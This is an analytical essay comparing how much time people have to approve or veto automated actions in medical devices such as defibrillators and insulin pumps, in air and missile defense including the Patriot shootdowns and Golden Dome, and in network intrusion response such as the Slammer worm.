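Doctors sometimes prescribe a wearable defibrillator for a few months while they decide whether a patient needs an implant. The device warns the wearer before it delivers a shock, and the wearer can press buttons to stop it. De Sensi and colleagues describe a European registry of 781 wearers, 22 of whom stopped a total of 47 shocks. The rhythm really was a sustained ventricular tachycardia in 24 of those episodes and came from the upper chambers of the heart in the rest.

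The veto also works as a test of consciousness. Someone who can deliberately press the buttons still has enough blood reaching the brain, so the shock can usually wait. An unconscious patient can't press them and gets the shock, just as an unconscious F-16 pilot can't override the automatic pull-up.

A wearable device can act only if the patient is wearing it. In the VEST trial, 48 people assigned to the device died, and only 12 of them were wearing it at the time of the fatal event.

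A successful shock doesn't always save a patient's life. Of the 20 VEST patients who received an appropriate shock, six died within 90 days. In DINAMIT, an earlier trial of ICDs implanted soon after a heart attack, 12 patients with the device died from abnormal rhythms, compared with 29 without it, but total deaths were about the same in both groups. Many of these patients had hearts so badly damaged that they died of other causes.

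### Brain stimulators

Some people with epilepsy have a stimulator implanted in the skull, with electrodes in or on the brain. Doctors program it to recognize the electrical patterns that appear as that person's seizures begin. When it detects one, it sends a short burst of current within a fraction of a second. A clinician watching the same signals would be unlikely to recognize the pattern and press a button before the seizure spread.

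It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from this speed. Seizures tend to become rarer over years of treatment, which suggests that stimulation slowly changes the brain as well as interrupting individual seizures.

Deep brain stimulation at a constant setting already helps many people with Parkinson's disease. Adaptive stimulators raise and lower the current in response to brain activity linked to symptoms, partly to avoid the side effects of too much stimulation. A setting that is slightly wrong for a minute rarely does lasting harm, so a doctor could make any one of these adjustments, but couldn't stay with the patient all day to make them all.

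### Anesthesia with the doctor in the room

During an operation, a clinician is already present to adjust the anesthetic, but a closed-loop system can take over that task. It measures the patient's brain waves and changes the flow of the drug to keep the patient at a chosen depth of anesthesia. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), nonbinding guidance from the US medical-device regulator, covers such systems. It lists possible benefits that include more consistent treatment and fewer simple manual adjustments, which leaves staff more time for the rest of the patient's care.

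Brain waves are only an indirect measure of how deeply someone is asleep. Other drugs, movement and electrical surgical tools can distort the reading, and if it falsely indicates that the patient is waking up, an automatic system will give more anesthetic. Anesthetics can also lower blood pressure, so if a second automatic system controls blood pressure, it will respond to what the first one does. The FDA recommends that manufacturers study such interactions.

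A device that works well can also hide a problem. If a patient is bleeding internally, a device can keep the blood pressure normal by giving more and more of a drug. The low-pressure alarm stays silent, and staff who would have noticed themselves raising the dose may not notice the device doing it. Europe's fast power reserves helped hide a frozen meter reading in a similar way in 2019. The FDA therefore recommends that medical devices show current and past doses, with alarms if necessary, and warn staff when delivery has been at its maximum for longer than expected.

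### Insulin every few minutes

People with type 1 diabetes don't produce insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. High glucose damages organs over years, while very low glucose can cause seizures or unconsciousness. An automated insulin system combines a glucose sensor, a pump and a program that adjusts the dose, typically every five minutes.

A faster computer would hardly improve an automated insulin pump, because the rest of the control loop is slow. The sensor sits under the skin, where glucose lags several minutes behind the level in the blood. Insulin from the pump also enters under the skin and takes about an hour or more to reach its full effect.

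Suppose a meal starts to raise blood glucose after 15 minutes, the sensor shows a clear rise 10 minutes later, and the insulin takes another 60 minutes to reach its full effect. By then, 85 minutes have passed since the meal began. A larger dose would bring glucose down sooner, but insulin can't be removed once it is in the body, so it could still be working after the body has absorbed the meal and push glucose too low.

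Most commercial systems therefore ask users to announce meals and estimate the carbohydrates. This gives the system a usable signal when the user decides to eat, well before glucose rises. But *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* points out that people often misjudge the amount or forget to enter it.

Trials usually measure success by *time in range*, the share of the day that glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per deciliter. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven trials of one widely used system, which increased time in range by 11.75 percentage points, or nearly three hours a day. The gain was similar in a trial with 102 children aged two to five, according to *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*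 (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials with 786 adults with type 2 diabetes and found a gain of more than five hours a day.

In the seven Control-IQ trials, the improvement was about as large at night as during the day. Most people don't eat at night, so quick responses to meals can't explain the nighttime improvement. The system helps because it keeps checking while everyone is asleep. It makes an adjustment every five minutes, or 288 a day, including 96 in an eight-hour night. A person would have enough time to make any one of these adjustments, but no patient or parent could keep making them day and night.

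Some newer systems don't need meal announcements. *Fully closed-loop systems* describes a study in which 16 adolescents at a camp tried three methods for three days each: entering carbohydrates, announcing meals without exact amounts, and announcing nothing. Average time in range was between 80% and 83% with all three, but the study was too small to show that the methods work equally well.

*Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial of a fully automated system with 26 adults on dialysis. Their glucose was in the target range 52.8% of the time with the system and 37.7% with conventional treatment, and most said they spent less time managing their diabetes. The only episode of severe low glucose in the automated period happened while the program was not running. Users can still have some control over such systems. The system described in *Lived experience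 of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* has optional "Boost" and "Ease Off" settings that make it give more or less insulin.

### Limits and fallback modes

The FDA recommends that manufacturers of closed-loop devices consider limiting the dose, how quickly it changes, and the total delivered over time, including any amount to which the body has not yet responded. This last limit is especially useful for insulin, because a program that didn't account for earlier doses could keep adding more while glucose was still high. A simpler limit applies to machines that mix oxygen with anesthetic gas, which should never deliver less than 21% oxygen, the share in ordinary air.

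A device switches to a *fallback mode* when it detects a fault. If a sensor comes loose, for example, a drug pump can alert the user and continue at a preset rate. To take over safely, the user needs to know why the device switched, how much of the drug it has given and how the patient's vital signs have changed. The FDA also tells manufacturers to consider how long the user will take to respond. A preset rate is useful only if it stays safe for at least that long.

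This kind of fallback suits insulin and anesthesia better than an ICD, whose user may be unconscious, so an ICD's backup has to be automatic too. *Utility of using far‐field R‐wave signals* (Okubo, Matsuzaki and colleagues, 2024) describes software for cases where an ICD misses some of the heart's signals during fibrillation, which longer detection times may make more likely. The software checks a second electrical signal, which covers a wider area of the heart, and can trigger treatment if the first signal misses beats.

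Evidence from manual treatment doesn't automatically apply to a device that makes the same decisions more often. The FDA gives the example of a study in which staff adjust an infusion once an hour according to a fixed table. If a device uses the same table but adjusts the infusion more often, the manufacturer has to consider whether the faster pace affects safety.

### Which devices a clinician could replace

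| Device | Rough time available | What a clinician could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy stimulator | Seconds | Choose the settings beforehand |
| ICD, for fibrillation | Minutes, with the chance of survival falling throughout | Give the shock, if already beside the patient |
| Closed-loop anesthesia | Usually minutes | The whole job, by hand |
| Adaptive stimulator for Parkinson's disease | Minutes or longer | Any single adjustment |
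| Automated insulin | Tens of minutes | Any single adjustment |

The ICD is the hardest to classify because a trained person with a defibrillator can also act in time, but only if they are already there. When Dutch ambulance crews saw fibrillation begin, they usually gave the first shock within two minutes. *Delayed time to defibrillation after in-hospital cardiac arrest* reports that even in hospitals, treatment was late in 30% of 6,789 cardiac arrests that needed a shock. Delays were more common after hours and in units without monitoring.

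Keeping someone beside one patient around the clock would take more than four full-time workers, possibly for years, and they would rarely need to act. In the VEST trial, only 1.3% of the people assigned to a wearable defibrillator needed a shock from it in about three months, and people get worse at noticing a signal when it is very rare.

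## Air and missile defense

A ship's crew can keep watch for months before a missile appears, much as an implanted defibrillator can go years without delivering a shock. The crew may then have less than a minute to act, and before firing they have to make sure the object on the radar isn't one of their own aircraft.

Shooting down a missile or aircraft takes six steps:

1. **Detect.** A radar or heat sensor picks up an object.
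2. **Track.** Repeated measurements show its speed and direction.
3. **Identify.** The crew or the computer works out what it is and whose. Military aircraft carry equipment called *identification friend or foe* (IFF), which answers a coded radio query. A correct answer is good evidence of a friend, but silence is weak evidence of an enemy, because the equipment may be broken.
4. **Assign.** Someone or something picks the weapon to use.
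5. **Fire.**
6. **Assess.** If the shot missed and there is time, the crew fires again.

Computers can track, assign and guide faster than any crew. People are mainly useful for identifying the target and deciding whether to fire.

### How the horizon sets the deadline

The curve of the Earth blocks a ship's view of a low-flying missile until it is close. The greatest distance at which a radar can see it is roughly:

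distance = 4.12 × (√h_radar + √h_missile)

The distance is in kilometers and the heights are in meters. The factor of 4.12 allows for the slight bending of radio waves around the Earth. A radar 20 meters above the sea can detect a missile flying at a height of 5 meters from about 28 kilometers away. A missile traveling at 300 meters per second, just below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 90 seconds, and one traveling at 850 meters per second covers it in about 32 seconds.

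The equipment uses much of that time. Suppose, using invented figures, that the radar takes 4 seconds to establish a track, and that the ship's own missile averages 900 meters per second and must hit the target at least 5 kilometers from the ship. To leave time for a second shot, the crew also needs 3 seconds to see whether the first one hit.

| Speed of incoming missile | Time from horizon to ship | Time to decide, with one shot | Time to decide, with time for a second |
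|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 92 s | 66 s | 54 s |
| 850 m/s | 32 s | 17 s | Less than 1 s |

A crew that takes 17 seconds to decide has no time to fire again at the faster missile if the first shot misses. The crew could instead fire two interceptors at once, which restores the time to decide but uses an extra interceptor whenever the first would have hit.

Raising the radar also helps, but the distance to its horizon grows only with the square root of its height, so quadrupling the height of the mast adds only about 18 kilometers. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 meters can detect the missile from 235 kilometers. If the aircraft can relay its data, the ship gets more than four and a half minutes of warning, even against the faster missile.

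### Where approval fits

A close-in gun, such as the US Navy's Phalanx, is a ship's last defense. It can hit a missile only in roughly the final two kilometers, which the missile covers in 2 to 7 seconds at the speeds above. That is too little time for anyone to usefully approve each burst, and a veto would have to come almost at once, so the crew's main decision is when to switch the gun to automatic.

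Short-range rockets leave more time. Without air resistance, a rocket fired at 45 degrees to a range R stays in the air for:

t = √(2R / g)

A rocket's flight lasts about 45 seconds for a range of 10 kilometers and 90 seconds for 40. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where each rocket will land and saves its interceptors for those heading toward people or important sites. In that time, an alert operator could approve a shot at one rocket, but not separate shots at a hundred. In a large salvo, people can realistically only set the rules and stop the firing if something looks wrong. A needless shot at a rocket mostly wastes an interceptor, so this loop is fairly safe to automate as long as friendly aircraft stay away.

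The Patriot, a US Army system, defends against both aircraft and ballistic missiles. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give the flight times of two Iraqi missiles as 3 to 4 minutes and 6 to 7 minutes. The crew has less time than that to respond because the radar can't detect the launch. They can run the system in automatic mode or in semi-automatic mode, in which they do the firing themselves.

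Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) give defenders the most time. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) puts the flight from North Korea to Boston at about 40 minutes. The engines burn for the first three to five minutes in most current designs. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes (the *midcourse phase*) before falling through the atmosphere in less than a minute.

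| Defense | Rough time available | Does human approval fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Close-in gun | 2 to 7 seconds | No. The crew switches on automatic fire beforehand |
| Ship's missiles against a low-flying missile | 30 to 90 seconds | Yes for one target, if the crew is ready |
| Rocket defense | 45 to 90 seconds | For single rockets. In a salvo, only a veto |
| Patriot against ballistic missiles | Up to a few minutes | Usually. In a heavy attack, perhaps only a veto |
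| Midcourse interception | 20 to 30 minutes | Yes, if few missiles arrive together |

Even with 20 minutes in midcourse, a crew may be unable to tell a warhead from a light decoy, because space has no air to slow the decoy and the two coast together. The American Physical Society rates the ability of current US systems to stop even North Korean ICBMs as low, and expects it to stay low for 15 years.

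### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of March 23, 2003. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, explains how the Tornado was shot down.

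As the Tornado began to descend, the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the screen showed it coming straight at the crew. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They queried its identification friend or foe (IFF) system and got no answer, so they fired in self-defense, as their rules allowed.

The inquiry found many contributing causes. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, though much narrower criteria would have fitted the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the battery crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery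 and couldn't see the wider airspace picture.

The Patriot crew had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. According to the inquiry, if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. They would have gained more by using part of that minute to collect evidence than by firing sooner.

In April 2003, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command center all made the same mistake. Having more people check a target takes longer and adds little protection if they all rely on the same wrong information.

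The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operation as largely automatic. Automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. US Patriot units shot down two coalition aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties, but because real missiles were so rare, those two shootdowns made up 18% of the units' 11 engagements.

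In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Army researcher Hawley (2007) traces the errors to decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft and missiles, but software updates didn't fully fix this and training didn't cover it. Crews practiced fixed drills more than judgment, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) adds that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

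Hawley recommended that soldiers make the real decision to fire and have more expertise than the Army had required. The Defense Science Board also wanted more operator control. Their argument is convincing when the sky is full of friendly aircraft, but a crew under heavy attack may still need the automatic mode. In either situation, a human who merely confirms the computer's label provides little protection, as in the Tornado case, where a person approved the shot.

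More recent mistakes have happened even with people in charge. In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two F/A-18s for enemy missiles and shot one down over the Red Sea, though both of the jet's aviators ejected safely. Sailors had previously had only seconds to decide when Yemen's Houthi rebels fired missiles, according to Fortune (2024). Navy investigators still called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", Task & Purpose reported. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a voice call, "Stop shooting at us", after which word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread for minutes without anyone giving orders. Even after a clear warning, a veto works only if someone knows they are responsible for using it.

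### Destroying a missile while its engines burn

Hitting an ICBM in its *boost phase*, while its engines are still burning, avoids the problem of decoys in space, because the missile has usually not released any yet. The missile is also a large, bright target during this phase. But the defense has to reach it within two to four minutes of launch.

The table gives the American Physical Society's calculated times, in seconds after launch, for two North Korean missiles, one with solid fuel and one with liquid fuel. The latest useful interception time is for a defense in orbit that doesn't try to protect Alaska or the northernmost US cities.

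| Event | Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect the launch | 30 | 45 |
| Enough data to aim an interceptor | 45 | 65 |
| Latest useful interception | 165 | 285 |
| Engines stop | About 170 | 289 |

An interceptor fired at the earliest moment has 120 seconds to reach the solid-fuel missile. Any *decision time*, in which people check whether the object is an ICBM or whether the sensors are working, is subtracted from those 120 seconds.

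Interceptors in orbit can't stay above North Korea. They keep circling the Earth, so the system needs enough of them to have one within reach at every moment. The less time each interceptor has to fly, the closer together they must be:

| Attack | Interceptors with no decision time | Interceptors with 30 seconds | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 liquid-fuel missile | 400 | 500 | 25% |
| 10 liquid-fuel missiles | 4,000 | 5,500 | 38% |
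| 1 solid-fuel missile | 1,600 | 3,600 | 125% |
| 10 solid-fuel missiles | 16,000 | 36,000 | 125% |

A rough calculation shows why 30 seconds matters so much more against solid fuel. The report assumes that interceptors accelerate at an average of 10 g to 4 kilometers per second. This takes about 40 seconds and costs them the equivalent of 20 seconds at full speed. Their reach in kilometers is therefore about:

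reach = 4 × (t_intercept − t_fire − 20)

Delaying firing from 45 seconds to 75 cuts an interceptor's reach against the solid-fuel missile from 400 kilometers to 280. Each interceptor covers an area proportional to the square of its reach, so the system needs (400/280)², or about twice as many interceptors. The American Physical Society's fuller calculation gives 2.25 times as many. Against the liquid-fuel missile, the same delay cuts reach only from 800 kilometers to 680, which raises the number of interceptors needed by about 40%.

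By the same rough formula, allowing a minute for the decision would multiply the number of interceptors needed against the solid-fuel missile by six, to about 10,000, and no number would be enough if the decision took 100 seconds.

A government can therefore buy decision time by adding interceptors. The report's cost estimates work out to about $19 million to $32 million per interceptor, including launch. The extra 2,000 interceptors needed to give people 30 seconds to think about a single solid-fuel missile would cost roughly $40 billion to $65 billion, or more than $1 billion per second. Cheaper commercial rockets and satellites could cut this by a factor of ten or more, though they might be less reliable.

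The physicist Frederick Lamb, who chaired the American Physical Society's study, applied the same reasoning to Russia and China in a 2026 talk. According to the abstract of Lamb (2026), *The "Golden Dome"*, the boost phase of a solid-fuel ICBM typically lasts about 170 seconds, but a missile from the nearest Russian base could hit Seattle after boosting for only 150 seconds. The defense probably couldn't fire before 45 seconds and would usually need another 30 or more to confirm an attack. With 30 seconds allowed for confirmation, defending the continental United States would require 4,000 orbiting interceptors against one missile and 40,000 against ten.

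All these totals assume one interceptor per missile and no failures, so they are closer to a minimum than a forecast.

For interceptors on ships or drones, a longer decision instead shortens the distance the interceptor can cover. The American Physical Society calculates that waiting 30 seconds reduces a fast interceptor's reach against the solid-fuel missile by about 135 kilometers. After that delay, no safe position near the coast would be close enough to stop that missile if it were launched from northern North Korea. *Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (Williams and Dahlgren, 2022) is more optimistic about drones, finding that they could stop a liquid-fuel North Korean missile from over international waters. The American Physical Society largely agrees for that type, at least if the drones fire without waiting. However, North Korea has since tested the Hwasong-18, which burns for a much shorter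 time.

*Space-Based Missile Defense with Early Interceptor Launch Strategies* (Priedhorsky and Wells, 2026) proposes launching interceptors as soon as the defense identifies a threat, before the missile's exact path is known, and adjusting their course as better data arrives. In the paper's simulations, this extends each interceptor's reach, so the system needs fewer of them. In the rough formula above, launching at 30 seconds instead of 45 would cut the number needed by about a quarter.

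Early launch might also let people veto an interception instead of having to approve it beforehand. If they could still order an interceptor to miss, they could use its flight time to check the target. But an interceptor launched at a false alarm would be gone from orbit, and the design needs engines with widely adjustable thrust. It also needs to detect the target reliably soon after the target launches, a difficult problem that Priedhorsky and Wells leave for later work.

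### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a missile defense for the whole United States, a program now called Golden Dome. Its director, General Michael Guetlein, told the Senate it would cost about $185 billion through 2035 (Guetlein 2026, *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America*). The order called for interceptors in orbit, but Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* reported in May 2026 that the program would go without them if industry couldn't make them affordable.

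Some supporters of Golden Dome think it has to run without people. At an event in August 2025, Lisa Porter, a former Pentagon research official, said the timelines ruled out a human in or on the loop: "There's not going to be a man" (transcript in Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, *Virtual CRT Space Based Interceptors*, 2025). A crew might have 20 minutes per missile against one or two missiles from a smaller country, she said, but Russia or China could launch many at once, add decoys, feed false data to the sensors and jam communications. No command center would then have a complete picture, so machines in many places would have to decide independently.

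Porter also calculated that an interceptor chasing a *hypersonic glider*, a fast weapon that can maneuver in the atmosphere, has less than about seven seconds between its last update from the ground and the moment its own sensor must find the target. The final guidance must therefore be automatic, though a person might still be able to approve the launch beforehand. Her argument about large attacks is stronger, but much of it concerns the number of decisions and broken communications, problems that more crews and better links could partly relieve. Boost-phase defense is the part of Golden Dome where the time limit alone comes close to ruling out human decisions.

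Dan Wald of Booz Allen Hamilton, one of the companies developing space-based interceptors, sees a supervisory role for people. In Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025), he describes software that recommends shots and reduces the crew from a dozen people to two. This would save time and reduce staffing costs.

Guetlein wants to let operators choose how much automation to use, "from none to fully automated". He said in an August 2026 speech at a missile-defense symposium that they would move toward full automation as a fight sped up, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*. Adjustable automation makes sense for Patriot because its procedures in 2003 suited a much heavier attack than the one its crews faced. For interceptors in orbit, the choice depends on how many the government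 has bought. If it buys 1,600 to stop one solid-fuel missile and operators take 30 seconds to decide, often no interceptor will be able to reach the missile.

In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Aaron Stein, Lewis and Lair modeled what happens if interceptors launch 15, 30 or 45 seconds after a missile does. For a missile that burns for only 100 seconds, each extra 15 seconds of delay roughly doubled the number of interceptors needed. They warn that launching at 15 seconds would leave practically no time for a decision, and the system might attack a peaceful space launch. China could also exploit this by launching cheap research rockets that look like ICBMs to the system's sensors, using up interceptors each time.

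Launching interceptors by mistake could itself be dangerous. The American Physical Society points out that a defense against North Korea might have to send dozens of interceptors over China, and any that missed could come down in China or Russia. It concludes that the system must recognize a real attack with very high confidence. The boost phase leaves almost no time to gain that confidence, so an automatic system would need to identify attacks from its sensor data far more reliably than people could from the same data. Its builders would have few real attacks to test it on.

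### Nuclear launch on warning

The United States keeps about 400 nuclear missiles in silos at known locations. *Launch on warning* means firing them after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. Missiles from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive. Officers need some of that time to check the warning and reach the president, and launch crews need some to receive and carry out the order. That might leave the president around ten minutes to decide, or less if the missiles came from a submarine near the coast.

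This deadline comes from policy, even though the warheads' flight time is physical. Launching the silo missiles within those ten minutes would save them from destruction, but it wouldn't stop the incoming warheads, so no decision in that time can prevent the harm of the attack. American submarines at sea would probably survive and could retaliate hours or days later. A president willing to rely on them could wait until it was clear whether an attack had happened, who was responsible and how large it was.

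Supporters of keeping the option to launch on warning argue that an enemy who expects to find empty silos has less reason to attack them. An attack might also kill the president or cut off communications with the submarines. These risks are reasons to protect communications and have a clear line of succession, and they may also justify some ability to launch quickly. But keeping the option also risks starting a nuclear war by mistake. In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on American warning screens as a large Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused more false alarms. Both times, officers checked the warnings against other sensors and found no missiles.

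Faster software for assessing warnings or a missile defense could give a president a few more minutes. Guetlein told the Senate that Golden Dome would "expand decision space". That is plausible for an attack by one or two missiles, which a leader might wait out if the defense had a good chance of stopping them. If hundreds were launched, some would probably get through, and the silos would still be at risk. Deciding in advance not to launch on warning would give a president hours instead of minutes and require no new hardware, but it would mean accepting that the silo missiles might be lost.

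A quick decision to intercept a missile in flight can save the people it is aimed at. Armies also approve some strikes on buildings and other ground targets within seconds, although a building rarely poses an immediate threat.

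## Network intrusion and response

A company may not notice an intruder in its computer network for weeks, whereas a missile crew usually knows within seconds that something is approaching. Yet some intruders start copying data within minutes of getting in.

Most intruders first break into a single computer or account through a software flaw or with a stolen password. They then move to other machines, looking for data to steal or for enough computers to hold to ransom. *Ransomware* scrambles the victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment to restore them.

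### Five loops with different deadlines

Software blocks malicious files and network traffic as they arrive. If something gets through, defenders can cut the affected machine or account off from the rest of the network. They then investigate which machines the intruder reached and remove the intruder from each one. Patching, which means installing corrected software, closes the flaws that let intruders in, ideally before anyone uses them.

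The table combines survey figures for 2025 with rough estimates for blocking, investigation and removal. The isolation deadlines come from the security company CrowdStrike (2026). *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports how long intruders went unnoticed and when attacks on new flaws began, based on investigations by the Google-owned firm Mandiant. The usual patching time comes from *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026).

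| Loop | Time available | Usual time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a file or packet | A fraction of a second | A fraction of a second, by software |
| Isolating a machine or account | 29 minutes on average before the intruder reaches a second machine, 27 seconds in the fastest case | Seconds for software, minutes or more for people, once they know |
| Investigating | Minutes to months, until the intruder steals or destroys something | Hours to weeks |
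| Removing the intruder | The same | Days to weeks, after a median of 14 days unnoticed |
| Patching | Often none, since attacks start a week before the patch on average | A median of 9 days after the organization detects the flaw |

Only the first loop always has to be automatic. It misses many intrusions, because many intruders no longer bring malicious software. They log in with valid passwords and use company-approved programs. CrowdStrike (2026) found no malware in 82% of its detections in 2025. With no malicious file to block, the outcome in those cases depended on how soon a person or an automated system noticed odd behavior and isolated the account.

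### How fast intruders spread

*Breakout time* is the period between an intruder's initial access and their first move to another system. It matters because one machine is much easier to clean than fifty. CrowdStrike's average for criminal intrusions in 2025 was 29 minutes, 65% faster than the year before, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024. In one intrusion, data began to leave the network within four minutes of initial access.

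CrowdStrike sells software that detects and stops intruders automatically, so it benefits when customers believe that people are too slow. Its figures may still be right, but the average breakout time excludes the quickest defenses, because an intruder stopped on the first machine never breaks out. The average also doesn't show how much the times vary. If three intruders took 5, 5 and 77 minutes, the average would be 29 minutes, but a team that needed 20 minutes to respond would be too late for two of them.

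The 27-second record comes from one intrusion, so it shows that a breakout can happen that fast, but not how common such breakouts are. The record can also only get shorter as CrowdStrike watches more networks.

Defenders also have less than the full breakout time to act, because they can't respond until they have a usable sign of the intrusion. If an alarm sounds after 10 minutes, they have 19 minutes left of the average 29-minute breakout time. But an intruder who reaches a second machine usually hasn't yet done the worst damage, so isolating both machines a few minutes late can still prevent most of it, unlike a late response to a generator that falls out of step.

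A trained person with a clear alarm and permission to act could isolate a laptop in a few minutes, well within the average breakout time. They would probably take too long if they investigated first, as Knight Capital's technicians did. For a 27-second breakout, software has to isolate the machine by itself.

CrowdStrike attributes the faster breakouts partly to attackers' use of AI. Kutscher agrees that attackers use AI to work faster, but writes that the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 still came from "fundamental human and systemic failures".

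### How long intruders go unnoticed

Investigators call the time between a break-in and its discovery *dwell time*. The median in Mandiant's 2025 investigations was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who got IT jobs under false pretenses.

According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), victims found evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, an outside party told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in 14%. In ransomware cases, the attackers told them 44% of the time, usually because they wanted payment.

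When detection takes days, a faster response gains very little. Suppose an intruder goes unnoticed for 14 days and the security team then takes an hour to isolate the machines. Software that isolated them in one minute would shorten the intruder's stay by 59 minutes, or 0.3%. Detecting the intruder one day sooner would gain about 24 times as much.

Mandiant's median probably overstates the typical dwell time, because organizations hire outside investigators for serious break-ins, not for those their software stopped within a minute. Mandiant also sells security services, though a long dwell time helps sell detection more than fast response. The two companies' figures are compatible, because an intruder can spread to a second machine in half an hour and then stay for two weeks. Defenders who miss the first half hour have a slower and much larger job.

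In cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that lets intruders return, the intruders stayed in the network for an average of 393 days. Many organizations delete their activity logs after 90 days, so by the time they investigate, they can't tell how the intruder got in or what they took. The retention period sets a deadline for investigators, and the organization can extend it by paying for more storage.

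One of Mandiant's figures does support a fast response. Some groups specialize in breaking in and then hand their access to another group, which steals data or installs ransomware. The median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in.

The second group can use the access whenever it likes, so it doesn't necessarily attack after 22 seconds. But defenders no longer have eight hours in which they can treat a minor infection as minor. Mandiant advises them to fix it while it is still on one machine, before an attacker starts moving through the network by hand. Software can do that for routine infections, which are often easy to recognize and clean up.

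### How long patching takes

Verizon (2026) reports that 31% of breaches in its annual study began with attackers exploiting a software flaw. Flaws overtook stolen passwords for the first time in the study's 19 years.

Abbasi works for Qualys, a security company that supplied Verizon with more than a billion anonymized records of flaws and fixes. The records cover flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists because attackers are already using them. In 2025, 35% of instances (each is one flaw on one machine) were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. About 9% had no prospect of being fixed soon.

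Organizations' median time from detecting a flaw to closing it stayed at 9 days, and they closed more flaws than ever. But the number of flaw instances grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years, so the number still open at day 28 grew from 31 million to 184 million.

Verizon's researchers suggest that the data may reveal a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on any process in which people rank the flaws, approve the changes and wait for a scheduled time to install them. Abbasi of Qualys, which sells such automation, concludes that organizations need to automate the whole process. The comparison with light is poor because organizations can change their approval rules and installation schedules. Some already patch faster, having fixed 63.7 million instances in 2025 before CISA listed the flaws.

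The backlog is growing mainly because of the number of decisions required. Verizon's researchers, quoted in IT Brew's *By the numbers*, describe "too many vulnerabilities and not enough time". The load has probably grown since. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month.

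Faster patching would help against later attackers, but it can't stop the first ones. Kutscher estimates that in 2025 exploitation began on average seven days before a patch existed. An organization that installed every patch within a second of release would still have been exposed for that week. Its best protection would have been to keep the vulnerable machine off the public internet, which doesn't require a fast decision.

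### The Slammer worm

A *worm* is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. The Slammer worm began to spread at about 05:30 UTC on January 25, 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines, and it infected at least 75,000 in all.

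Going from one machine to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings. At 8.5 seconds each, that is under two and a half minutes, although the worm actually slowed after about three minutes because its own traffic was clogging the internet. To keep infections below 1% of their eventual total, defenders would have had to notice the worm, work out how it spread and block it worldwide within about 80 seconds of the first infection.

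Infections by Code Red, a worm from 2001, doubled every 37 minutes. At that rate the worm would have needed more than 11 hours to reach the 359,000 machines it infected, which gave people at least a chance to respond. It spread more slowly than Slammer because it had to wait for a reply from each machine it contacted, while Slammer fit into a single message and needed no reply.

Within an hour, people had set many networks to block Slammer's messages, which relieved the congestion. But Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that even the earliest blocking began long after the worm had infected almost every machine it could. They concluded that defenses against worms had to be automatic, and noted that a worm that went silent after ten minutes might have taken hours or days to identify.

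Slammer is the clearest case of a network attack too fast for people to stop. It carried no destructive instructions, and the damage, which included failed cash machines and canceled flights, came mostly from congestion. Administrators had about a minute to block the attack, but Microsoft had released a patch about six months earlier, and those who had installed it didn't need to react that quickly.

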